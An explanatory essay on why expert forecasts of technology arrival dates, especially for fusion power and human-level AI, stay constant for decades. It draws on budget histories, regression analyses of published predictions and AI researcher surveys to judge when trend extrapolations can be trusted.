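# Why expert predictions of technology arrival dates stay the same for decades, and when trend extrapolations can be trusted

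## What a predicted arrival date states, and how it can stand still

Technology forecasting means predicting when a machine, material or technique will exist, how well it will perform and how quickly people will adopt it. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became a structured discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to identify technologies of military importance. Private companies took it up widely in the 1960s and 1970s.

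Forecasters often give an arrival date, the calendar year by which they expect a technology to reach a stated milestone. According to an old joke, fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, is 30 years away and always will be. Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar reputation. By contrast, people have forecast the progress of computer hardware for decades by extending a line on a graph, and the trend has mostly continued. A year alone leaves out most of what a reader needs to know to judge either kind of forecast.

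### The four parts of an arrival forecast

A complete arrival forecast includes a milestone, a date, a probability and the conditions the forecaster assumes. "A 50% chance that a fusion plant will supply a public grid by 2045, if governments keep funding at its present level" has all four. "Fusion is 20 years away" has only a date and a vague milestone. Lecture notes from Universiti Malaysia Pahang give a similar list of requirements: a time period, a technology, the characteristics it will have, their probability, and assumptions that the forecaster has defined and supported. Public statements usually omit the probability and the assumptions.

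The assumptions matter because they decide what counts as a miss. A forecast that holds only if something else happens is conditional. One fusion researcher told the technology site Gizmodo that the work might take one to five decades, with progress in proportion to resources and funding. Suppose a forecaster said in 1980, "20 years, if the budget doubles". If the budget then fell, what happened by 2000 would not test the forecast. But forecasters leave most such conditions unstated, so they can also add one afterwards to excuse a miss, and listeners can't tell whether it was assumed from the start.

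*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, recommends putting the condition into the question by asking how the date would move under a different level of investment, instead of asking for a date. The report recommends this because a probability alone gives a decision-maker little idea of what any particular action would change.

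It is also easy to confuse the probability that a technology arrives by a given date with the share of respondents who expect it by then. In an industry survey covered by World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*, 53% of respondents expected fusion electricity on the grid by 2035 and 84% expected it before the end of the 2030s. A company that thinks arrival by 2035 is slightly more likely than not counts toward the 53% just as much as a company that is certain of it, so the figure doesn't show that any respondent put the chance at 53%.

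### How the milestone changes the answer

Fusion shows how far apart the milestones for one technology can be. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in Livermore, California, produced more energy from a fusion reaction than the laser light had delivered to the fuel. If the milestone is laboratory proof of that kind, fusion has arrived. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that the output was only about one percent of the input if the energy needed to make the laser beams is included. The physicist John Holdren noted, in a discussion on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, that the laboratory had repeated its ignition four times in a year, while a commercial plant would have to do so about ten times a second.

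A first working plant comes later, and commercial use, at a price buyers will pay, comes later still. The Fusion Industry Association (2024), the trade body for private fusion companies, puts scientific proof of concept in the mid-2020s, pilot plants in operation in the early 2030s and commercial fusion in the mid-2030s. In its survey, the association asks companies separately when a plant will first deliver electricity to the grid and when one will be cheap or efficient enough to be commercially viable.

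Older sources left much longer gaps between a demonstration plant and commercial power. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected published remarks on how distant fusion was. One article from 2005 gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant and called commercial power "another fifty years away". They recorded this as 20 years to the demonstration and 70 years to commercial use. A second remark in the same article also put commercial power another fifty years away, but they recorded that one as 50 years. The first figure counts the fifty years from 2025 and the second counts them from 2005, and the wording allows both.

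Anyone who wants a single arrival date has to pick a milestone. In *Fusion Energy*, a *Scientific American* article, Moyer reported the laser scientist Edward Moses's claim that he could build an engineering prototype by 2020 and connect a working power plant to the grid by 2030. Moyer concluded that a practical reactor was about 20 years away. A writer more interested in the prototype could have taken "10 years away" from the same claim.

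Sarma and colleagues divide AI forecasts in a similar way. They separate three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; widely sold products use it; and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right. In one survey, AI researchers' median dates were 2047 and 2116 for two milestones that an outsider could easily mistake for the same thing.

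Nor can one assume a standard delay between the stages. Sector-wide productivity gains in US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. (Having users is not the same as raising productivity, so the second case shows only that the step from capability to use can be short.)

### Two ways for a date to stand still

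Suppose that in 1990, 2000 and 2010, two forecasters, Anna and Ben, predict when the same milestone will be reached. Each time, Anna says "30 years" and Ben says "2020".

| Year of the forecast | Anna's years-away figure | Anna's arrival date | Ben's years-away figure | Ben's arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 30 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| 2000 | 30 | 2030 | 20 | 2020 |
| 2010 | 30 | 2040 | 10 | 2020 |

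Anna says every year that the technology is 30 years away, and Ben says every year that it will arrive in 2020. Both can claim that they have never changed their answer, and in 1990 their forecasts are identical. The years-away figure is the predicted arrival date minus the year in which the forecast is made. Anna's figure stays at 30 because her arrival date moves one year later each year, so it is a receding date. Ben's arrival date is fixed, so his figure shrinks by one each year.

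Only Anna's record looks suspicious. By her own estimates, twenty years of work brought the milestone no closer. She has twice dropped a date well before anyone could check it, and if she keeps doing this, nobody will ever be able to. Yet by 2010 nothing has shown her to be wrong, because her earliest date is still ten years away. The problem may have turned out to be harder than anyone knew in 1990, in which case she was right to move the date. In some circumstances, "30 years" also remains the correct answer even without any bad news.

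Ben's record looks better than it is. If work stalled between 1990 and 2010 and he still predicts 2020, he now expects ten years to be enough for what he once thought would take thirty, and he should explain what will go faster. His prediction can at least be tested in 2020, but a miss would refute him only if he had been sure. If he gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by then, he thought a miss was as likely as a hit.

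Real forecasts come in both forms. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) looks back on 60 years in plasma physics and describes a more extreme pattern than Anna's. The reactor was said to be 10 years away when the fusion programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20 years old, and so on. By his account, the predicted arrival date moved two years later for every year that passed. This rests on one physicist's memory of briefings he attended, not on a count of documents. He also remembers people telling the 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use, so a receding date is poor evidence that a technology will never arrive.

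Private fusion companies, by contrast, have so far kept roughly to a fixed date. More than two-thirds of the 35 firms in a 2021 survey expected fusion electricity to enter the grid in the 2030s. Five years later, Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reported that 71% of firms expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s, though the pool of firms had grown and the wording differs a little.

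### What a single year leaves out

An honest prediction of an arrival date summarizes a range of possible years, each with its own probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2030, 25% in 2035, 25% in 2045 and 20% in 2070. Her most likely year, or mode, is 2030. Her median is 2035, the first year by which she thinks the milestone is at least 50% likely to have arrived (30% plus 25% makes 55%). Her average, or mean, is 2043, because the 20% chance of arrival in 2070 pulls it later. She could truthfully give any of these three years as her predicted arrival date.

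If she moves the last 20% from 2070 to "never", the mode and the median stay the same, but the mean no longer exists. That is one good reason to prefer the median to the mean. But the median doesn't show how widely her forecast is spread. A second forecaster could have the same median of 2035 and be nearly certain that the technology will arrive between 2033 and 2037. A government planning power stations would want to know which of the two forecasts it had been given.

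Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, found this difference in his own forecast. In his 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he reported that for ten years he had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) of roughly human level for 2025. When he tried to put numbers on his beliefs, 2025 turned out to be only the mode. The mean was 2028, which he said was later because he had never counted the probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. Because Legg had stated a range and not just "2025", Carl Shulman could object in a comment that anyone that confident needed to explain why equally well-informed people disagreed.

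Legg has since kept close to those years. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave a 50% chance of an agent by that year that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. So whether his date has stayed fixed or slipped into the 2030s depends on which of the two he meant in 2009. Minimal AGI seems closer to "roughly human level", but we can't be sure from that phrase alone.

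Readers can mistake one statistic for another even when the forecasters have published both. The year in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, was the most likely (modal) year, while lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had to correct newspaper reports about its forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, also from the group, now lists the modal year and the median date in separate columns.

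### Doubling times and straight lines

All the dates so far rest on somebody's judgement. The other way to predict a date is to measure how fast something has been improving and assume it will keep improving at that rate. This is simplest for exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same percentage every year and so always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time.

Suppose a dollar buys 1,000 calculations a second in 2000 and the figure doubles every two years, or grows about 41% a year. It reaches 2,000 in 2002, 4,000 in 2004, 32,000 in 2010 and 1,024,000 in 2020. The first decade adds 31,000 and the second adds 992,000. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks flat in the early years and rises steeply in the last few, even though the growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic scale, equal multiples are the same distance apart, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as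 tall as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

Extrapolating a trend means continuing its line beyond the last measurement. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Vanston (2003), in *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results*, considers the method normally valid when the factors that control the trend are well defined and fairly constant, and of limited value when they are in flux. The National Research Council gives a similar warning about driving forces that change. The advice is sound but hard to apply, because a forecaster can rarely tell in advance which forces will stay constant.

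A trend line also gives a date only for the quantity it plots. In the same 2009 post, Legg extrapolated the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers to about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He had no trend to extend for the algorithms, so he relied on his reading of neuroscience and machine learning.

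Anyone who has to use such dates faces three questions. Why do experts' estimates stay the same for decades, and when are the experts right not to change them? How do waves of publicity and changes in share prices affect the estimates? When can an extrapolated trend be trusted?

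## Six decades of fusion estimates

In February 1968, under the headline "Power within 30 years", *Science News* reported that David Rose, a fusion researcher at MIT, expected full-scale development of fusion power to begin within five years. He thought it might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid, for a total of 25 to 35 years, or arrival between 1993 and 2003. Fifty years later, Temming looked back at the item in the magazine's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* and wrote that optimistic estimates put the first fusion plants on the grid no sooner than 2040. That was at least 22 years away, so the expected wait had shortened by at most 13 years in half a century.

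Three years after Rose, Richard Post of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California gave a much earlier date in *Fusion* (Post, 1971). His chart put the first applications of fusion power in the 1980s, and he expected its economic and environmental aspects to be "in full swing by 1990". Fusion fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and for years magnetic fields had failed to hold plasmas for long enough. Post had reason for hope because a Soviet tokamak (a ring-shaped magnetic chamber) had recently held one at about 10 million degrees for about 10 milliseconds. A steadily running reactor would need about 100 million degrees and a holding time of tenths of a second or more, so Post was extrapolating about tenfold in temperature and at least tenfold in time.

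He attached three conditions to his estimate of 1990: plasma physics had to progress as he projected over the next five years, the research budget had to rise, and engineering work had to grow. He also called himself an optimist and warned that no decisive experiment had yet proved fusion feasible.

### What 45 publications can show

Two predictions are too few to show a pattern. Takeda and colleagues collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for fusion terms combined with phrases such as "years away" and "always years", and also followed references. For each text, they recorded how many years away its author put fusion, using the midpoint of any range. They sorted the estimates by milestone, either a first plant that sends power to the grid or a first commercial plant.

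Their first model is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the years-away figure and t is the year of publication. A fixed arrival date would give a slope b of −1. If the joke were exactly true, the slope would be 0. They found −0.25 for a first plant and −0.43 for a commercial one, so a first plant came 2.5 years closer per decade and a commercial plant 4.3 years closer. (In one sentence of their text they swap the two slopes, but the figures per decade in the next sentence agree with their table.)

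Neither slope is statistically significant. The p-values are 0.21 and 0.17, so if the true slope were zero, scatter alone would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five or six. The straight-line fits therefore don't rule out the joke. They are evidence against a fixed date for the first plant, which would give a slope of −1. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.19, which puts the slope nearly four standard errors from −1.

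The second model, a curve, fits better than the line. It explains 34% of the variation in the first-plant estimates, compared with 7% for the line, and 45% of the variation in the commercial-plant estimates, compared with 8%. Both curves are statistically significant. The first-plant curve peaks in 2006 at 29 years away, the commercial-plant curve peaks in 2001 at 53 years away, and both then fall. Takeda and colleagues concluded from the first-plant curve that fusion had been 19.3 years away thirty years earlier, then 28.3, then 27.8, and was 17.8 years away when they wrote.

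| Year | Fitted years-away figure, first plant | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

On this reading, the predicted date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by about ten in the second, then stayed at 2040. This result is more interesting than the paper's conclusion that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking".

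The data are weak evidence, though. Only one of the first-plant figures dates from before 2000. It comes from a 1989 text in which fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away", and the past tense suggests that the author may have been recalling an older promise. The fitted value for 1992, and therefore the whole rising half of the curve, depends on that remark. A 2020 entry of 15 years refers to the first burning plasma, an experimental result rather than a power plant.

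The commercial figures have a different problem, which is that 11 of the 26 come from authors who were repeating the joke or arguing against it. Takeda and colleagues recorded an estimate of 50 years from a 2011 book written partly to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Another figure comes from a 2018 chapter that Takeda co-wrote, which mentions the "longstanding quip" about 30 years. Takeda and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that authors can choose which number to quote, so the number should reflect what those authors feel.

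But the number of years in the joke has changed. According to IFP, a think tank, physicists in the 1970s said that a reactor was always 20 years away. In Takeda and colleagues' table, the number is 25 or 30 in 1986, 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 to 2020. These numbers alone rise and fall much as the fitted curve does. A search for "always years" was bound to find many such jokes, and some of the apparent progress since 2001 is probably a change in which version people repeat.

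### Dates with a price attached

Post had said that his timetable depended on money, but not how much. Five years later, the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) estimated the cost of meeting each of several dates. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five programmes, called Logics, and estimated when a demonstration reactor could operate under each. The demonstration reactor was meant to let industry move readily to commercial plants.

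| Programme | Demonstration reactor operates | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Logic II: moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Logic IV: accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Logic II is slower than Logic IV but costs more, because the government has to run the laboratories for 12 more years. Logic V costs the most because it funds more machines in parallel.

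The dates also depended on experimental results. Under Logic III, ERDA would review tokamak results in 1979. It expected the demonstration in 1995 if they were good, in 1998 if they were fair, and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If they were poor, it would reassess the programme and give no date. The 1976 forecast therefore included several dates, and 1998 applied only to one budget and one set of results.

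In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, the U.S. Congress then set a national goal of operating a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century", a date near the middle of the table, with a smaller engineering device by 1990. It found that funds, not technical barriers, were limiting progress, and that the programme's budget needed to double within seven years. The Department of Energy, which by then ran the programme, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). The final Act specified no funding amounts, which Congress left to its yearly budget bills.

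Official descriptions of the milestone also differed. Congress wrote that the demonstration plant need not compete on price with other energy sources. Three years later, *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, said the same plant would demonstrate the "economic viability" of fusion, a much harder goal.

The program did not get the money. In the table below, the 1982 and 1983 appropriations are from GAO, the 1986 appropriation is from OTA, Congress's technology assessment office, and the 1994 appropriation is from the American Institute of Physics (AIP 1994). Amounts are in millions of dollars. The table understates the gap because ERDA's amounts are in 1978 dollars and the rest are in each year's dollars.

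| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Expected under the 1980 Act | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 493 | 451 |
| 1983 | 389 | 715 | 616 | 466 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | – | 362 |
| 1994 | 689 | 1,030 | – | 344 |

US consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1978 and 1982, so the 1982 budget was worth only about $305 million in ERDA's 1978 dollars, less than even Logic II required. By 1994 the budget was worth about $150 million, a seventh of the amount in Logic III. Even without adjusting for inflation, the budget was down to $287 million in 2008, according to the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences*.

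By 1983 the department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant and planned a single test reactor of intermediate performance instead. The Department of Energy (1985) explained that the goal of a working reactor by 2000 had become less urgent as the energy crisis eased. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, concluded in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2005) that the government never implemented the Act.

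So the years 1998 and 2000 passed without testing either forecast. For low spending, ERDA had predicted that a reactor might never come.

The same mechanism can keep an estimate of the years remaining nearly constant. Suppose that the remaining work costs $15 billion and a forecaster assumes that the government will spend $750 million a year, so she estimates 20 years. The government then spends only $250 million a year. After ten years, $12.5 billion of work remains, and if she still assumes that spending is about to rise to $750 million a year, she estimates about 17 years. Each year her estimate falls by actual spending divided by assumed spending, in this case a third of a year. If the money only keeps the laboratories open and produces no progress, her estimate will stay at 20 years even if her view of the physics never changes.

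The American dates roughly fit the simplification that fusion is always about 20 years away. ERDA's reference date was 22 years away in 1976, and Congress's was about 20 years away in 1980. In 2021 the US National Academies set out steps towards a pilot plant that would run by 2040, 19 years away.

### Whether money explains the delay

Many people in the field think that low funding helps explain the delay. Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. He writes that budgets followed the price of oil, and that the programme stagnated for twenty years after they collapsed. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded a fusion company, says in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that many researchers left during the lean years and never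 came back, so the field lost practical experience as well as time. Both men have an interest in larger budgets, but the spending figures support their account.

Post's forecast is harder to excuse in this way. US spending on fusion rose from about $30 million a year when he wrote to $451 million in 1982, roughly a sixfold increase after inflation. His condition that the budget should not stagnate was met for the first decade, yet the 1980s brought no applications of fusion power. He never said how large the budget had to become, so a defender could still claim that it was too small.

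Machines that governments did pay for give a cleaner test of the estimates. The Department of Energy built a $314 million tokamak at Princeton and hoped that in 1986 it would reach break-even, the point at which fusion reactions release as much power as is put in to heat the plasma. Windridge (2018), in *Nuclear fusion*, reports that neither this machine nor its European counterpart, JET, ever reached it. JET's best result was 64% of break-even, in 1997. More than twenty years after Post described the remaining plasma instabilities as the last hurdle before scientific feasibility, the best tokamaks still fell short of break-even.

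The National Ignition Facility, the laser laboratory in Livermore, also missed its target dates despite heavy funding. According to Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, its cost rose from a projected $1 billion to at least $4 billion, and its managers moved their target for ignition from 2010 to 2012. In 2016 a government review questioned whether the facility could ignite its fuel in its existing configuration. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, ten years after the revised target.

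ITER, a much larger tokamak that an international partnership is building in France, has slipped further. It grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the partners signed the formal agreement in 2006. Fumento recounts that by 2017 they had moved the first plasma from 2020 to 2025 and full fusion from 2023 to 2035, while the estimated cost had quadrupled to €20 billion. A physicist who had worked on JET told Windridge that his colleagues had underestimated both the scale of the work and the difficulty of paying for it. These two errors are hard to separate, because the managers of a project that needs four times its estimated cost will run short of money even though the original mistake was underestimating the work.

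Post named radiation damage to the reactor wall as one of the few engineering problems that nobody had faced elsewhere, but he thought some designs could keep the damage small. In May 2026 Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California told Gizmodo that materials were still the biggest obstacle. Reactor parts must survive extreme heat and radiation for years, and a plant must also produce and recycle its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, at rates that nobody has demonstrated. Budget cuts in the early 1980s caused some of this delay by slowing research on reactor materials.

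Lack of money is probably enough to explain why nobody built a demonstration plant by 2000. But ERDA's money might not have produced one that worked, because the plant would have depended on results from earlier machines, and the ones that governments did fund missed their physics targets by a decade or more.

### Target dates in late 2026

In 2024 the ITER Organization announced a further delay. It now planned to begin research operations in 2034 and to start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel of a future power plant, in 2039. ITER will not supply electricity even then. Its European successor, a demonstration plant called DEMO, is due to operate in the 2050s, according to a 2019 roadmap that Takeda and colleagues cite.

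Other target dates are earlier, and they refer to several different milestones.

| Who set the date | Milestone | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy, in a 2023 agreement with Microsoft | First electricity for a customer | 2028 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in 2024 | First commercial plant on the grid | Early 2030s |
| US National Academies, in 2021 | Pilot plant running | 2040 |
| UK government | Completion of STEP, a prototype that generates electricity | 2040 |

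In the Fusion Industry Association's 2026 survey, 71% of companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s, close to the figure of about three in four in 2022. Individual researchers are more cautious about what will happen first. Romero Talamás told Gizmodo that within ten years a machine would probably produce more energy than all its equipment consumes, and that large-scale deployment would follow. Paz-Soldan describes a "decadal timescale" for pilot plants but says this is not a promise of fusion in exactly ten years.

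In June 2026, Realta Fusion announced that its machine had powered a series of light bulbs (Lobner, 2026, *First generation of electric power from a fusion machine reported*). The company converted the energy of charged particles directly into electricity, an idea Post was already testing in 1971. This is a real step, but it doesn't mean the machine produced more electricity than it used.

Companies have missed fixed dates before. In late 2014 Lockheed Martin said it would build a test version of a compact reactor within a year, a prototype within five years and an operational device within five more. The ten years ended in 2024 without an operational device. Fumento reports that an MIT physicist said at the outset that the company seemed to be ignoring the basic physics of magnetic confinement.

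Today's predicted dates will be a fairer test than the 1976 ones in one respect, because more of the money has arrived. A chart that Paz-Soldan reproduces shows total funding rising from around $1 billion in 2020 to roughly $7 billion in 2024, mostly through private investment in new companies. But ERDA's $15.5 billion for Logic III would be about $75 billion in 2024 prices. More than 50 companies now share about a tenth of that sum, though they start with fifty years of research that ERDA did not have.

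## Estimates for human-level AI since the 1970s

In 1972 Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. He published the answers in *Nature* in 1973. Nearly all the respondents thought it would take at least 20 years (1992 or later), and many thought it would take 50 years or more (2022 or later).

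Nobody repeated Michie's poll at regular intervals, and the longest-running survey of AI researchers began only in 2016. For most of the time in between, the record consists mainly of predictions that individuals happened to publish.

### What 95 predictions have in common

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a collection of these predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the future of AI, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

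Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the author gave a range, the year with a 50% probability if the author gave one, and the median expert's year if the prediction summarized several experts' views. Some authors had predicted AI short of human level, and others AI well beyond it. If they gave no other date, Armstrong used that one, because roughly as many of these predictions were for AI below human level as above it.

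Converting predictions to single years involved some guesswork. For example, a 1980 prediction of human-level AI "within thirty years" could be recorded as 1995, the midpoint of the range, or as 2010, the end date. The predicted arrival is 15 years away in the first case and 30 in the second.

The predicted dates differ widely. Gaps of fifty years are common, and seven dates lie beyond 2100. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. An even spread over the next 75 years would have put only about 13% in that range. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that people prefer to predict AI that far ahead.

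The count combines predictions from six decades, so it cannot distinguish between two explanations for the cluster of 34. If those predictions come from many different decades, the arrival date kept receding. If most of them come from the 2000s, they show only that many people at that time expected AI in the 2020s.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had passed without human-level AI. Most were made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s, and the number of years they gave until human-level AI was distributed much as in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala took this similarity as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. But a prediction can only fail once its date has passed, so a sample of failed predictions will contain few long-range ones, no matter how people arrived at them.

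Another popular theory about AI predictions is the Maes-Garreau law, proposed in 2007 by Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, and named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. If this were true, a 35-year-old who expects to live to 80 would say that AI is 45 years away, and a 65-year-old would say 15. People who said "20 years" out of habit would say it at any age.

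Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. The predicted arrival of AI fell within five years of the predictor's expected death in only 12 of these cases, or 22%. If the differences had been spread evenly over thirty years in either direction, with no link to age, about 18% would have come that close. So the data give almost no support to the Maes-Garreau law.

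### A misread column

The paper's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts had made similar predictions. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 non-expert predictions put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years away. They found no sign that experts added anything to forecasts of when AI would arrive.

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error. The public dataset has a column for predictions that rest on "expert authority", which describes how someone arrived at a date, but no column for whether that person is an expert. Exactly 62 predictions have the "expert authority" label, and Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the column.

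The label "expert" seems to cover experts who gave a date without further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who argued from a model, such as the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, therefore counted as non-experts. The journalist Brad Darrach, who declared in 1970 that AI was imminent, counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups because they gave reasons on some occasions but not others.

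Grace did not have time to reclassify the predictions and repeat the analysis. But AI Impacts had an edited version of the dataset that sorted people by occupation, and Armstrong used these groups for a new count.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
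| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but the groups' predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. The AGI researchers may know more about the problem, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. Human-level AI's reputation for always being about 20 years away probably comes more from AGI researchers and futurists than from the rest of the field.

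The correction removes one reason for thinking that experts predict AI no better than anyone else, but it does not show that they predict it well. The cluster remains, because the 34 predictions are in the 16-to-25-year range whoever made them.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Published predictions are a biased sample, because people with a striking date are more likely to publish one. A survey can reduce this bias by including researchers who would never have volunteered a date. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run four such surveys since 2016, each time inviting researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They ask when there will be high-level machine intelligence, which they define as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

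The respondent numbers below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio about the latest survey round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
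| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Each median date comes from what AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) calls a "complicated aggregate forecast". Respondents give several pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within thirty. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 30%. The average is 53%, so the group's median date is 2040 or earlier, even though two of the three have median dates after 2040.

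The forecasts are also conditional on scientific work continuing without major negative disruption.

Between 2016 and 2022 the median date moved by only two years, from 2061 to 2059. The years-away figure fell from 45 to 37, mostly because six years had passed, whereas in the fusion joke that figure never falls. A nearly fixed date is roughly what one would expect if AI had progressed about as fast as researchers predicted in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports that 65% of respondents to the 2016 survey said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, so they were not assuming slow progress.

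*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported a median date of 2047 from the 2023 survey. It describes this as 13 years earlier than in 2022, which implies a 2022 date of 2060, not the 2059 that AI Impacts first published. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. By December 2024 the median date was another five years earlier, at 2042. Over the whole eight years, the predicted wait fell by 27 years, more than three times as much as it would have if the predicted date had stayed the same.

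Some of this movement may come from changes in who answered. AI Impacts does not survey the same people each round, and the people who publish at AI conferences change quickly. For the latest survey, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample. The results were also more than 18 months old when they came out.

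The 2023 forecast also covered a wide range of years, giving high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as it moved between 2022 and 2023. But wording can explain a change over time only if the wording itself changed, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than any of its dates.

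### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable, which it calls full automation of labor. The answers are decades later. In 2016, the median answer put a 50% chance of this 100 years away. The median date was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024.

Respondents to the latest survey expect full automation of labor 56 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is hard to make sense of. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

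Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because it requires both capable machines and companies that put them to use. This is not a good explanation for the researchers' predictions, because the question was about when occupations will be fully *automatable*, and a job can be automatable long before any employer automates it.

According to the survey paper, the reason the gap is so large is unknown, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions are asked probably contribute. One plausible explanation is that "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" brings particular jobs to mind. Someone who pictures a surgeon or a kindergarten teacher may think of parts of the work they overlooked when considering tasks in general. Some people may also have trouble imagining that society would let machines do these jobs, and so answer as if the question were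 about adoption, despite its wording.

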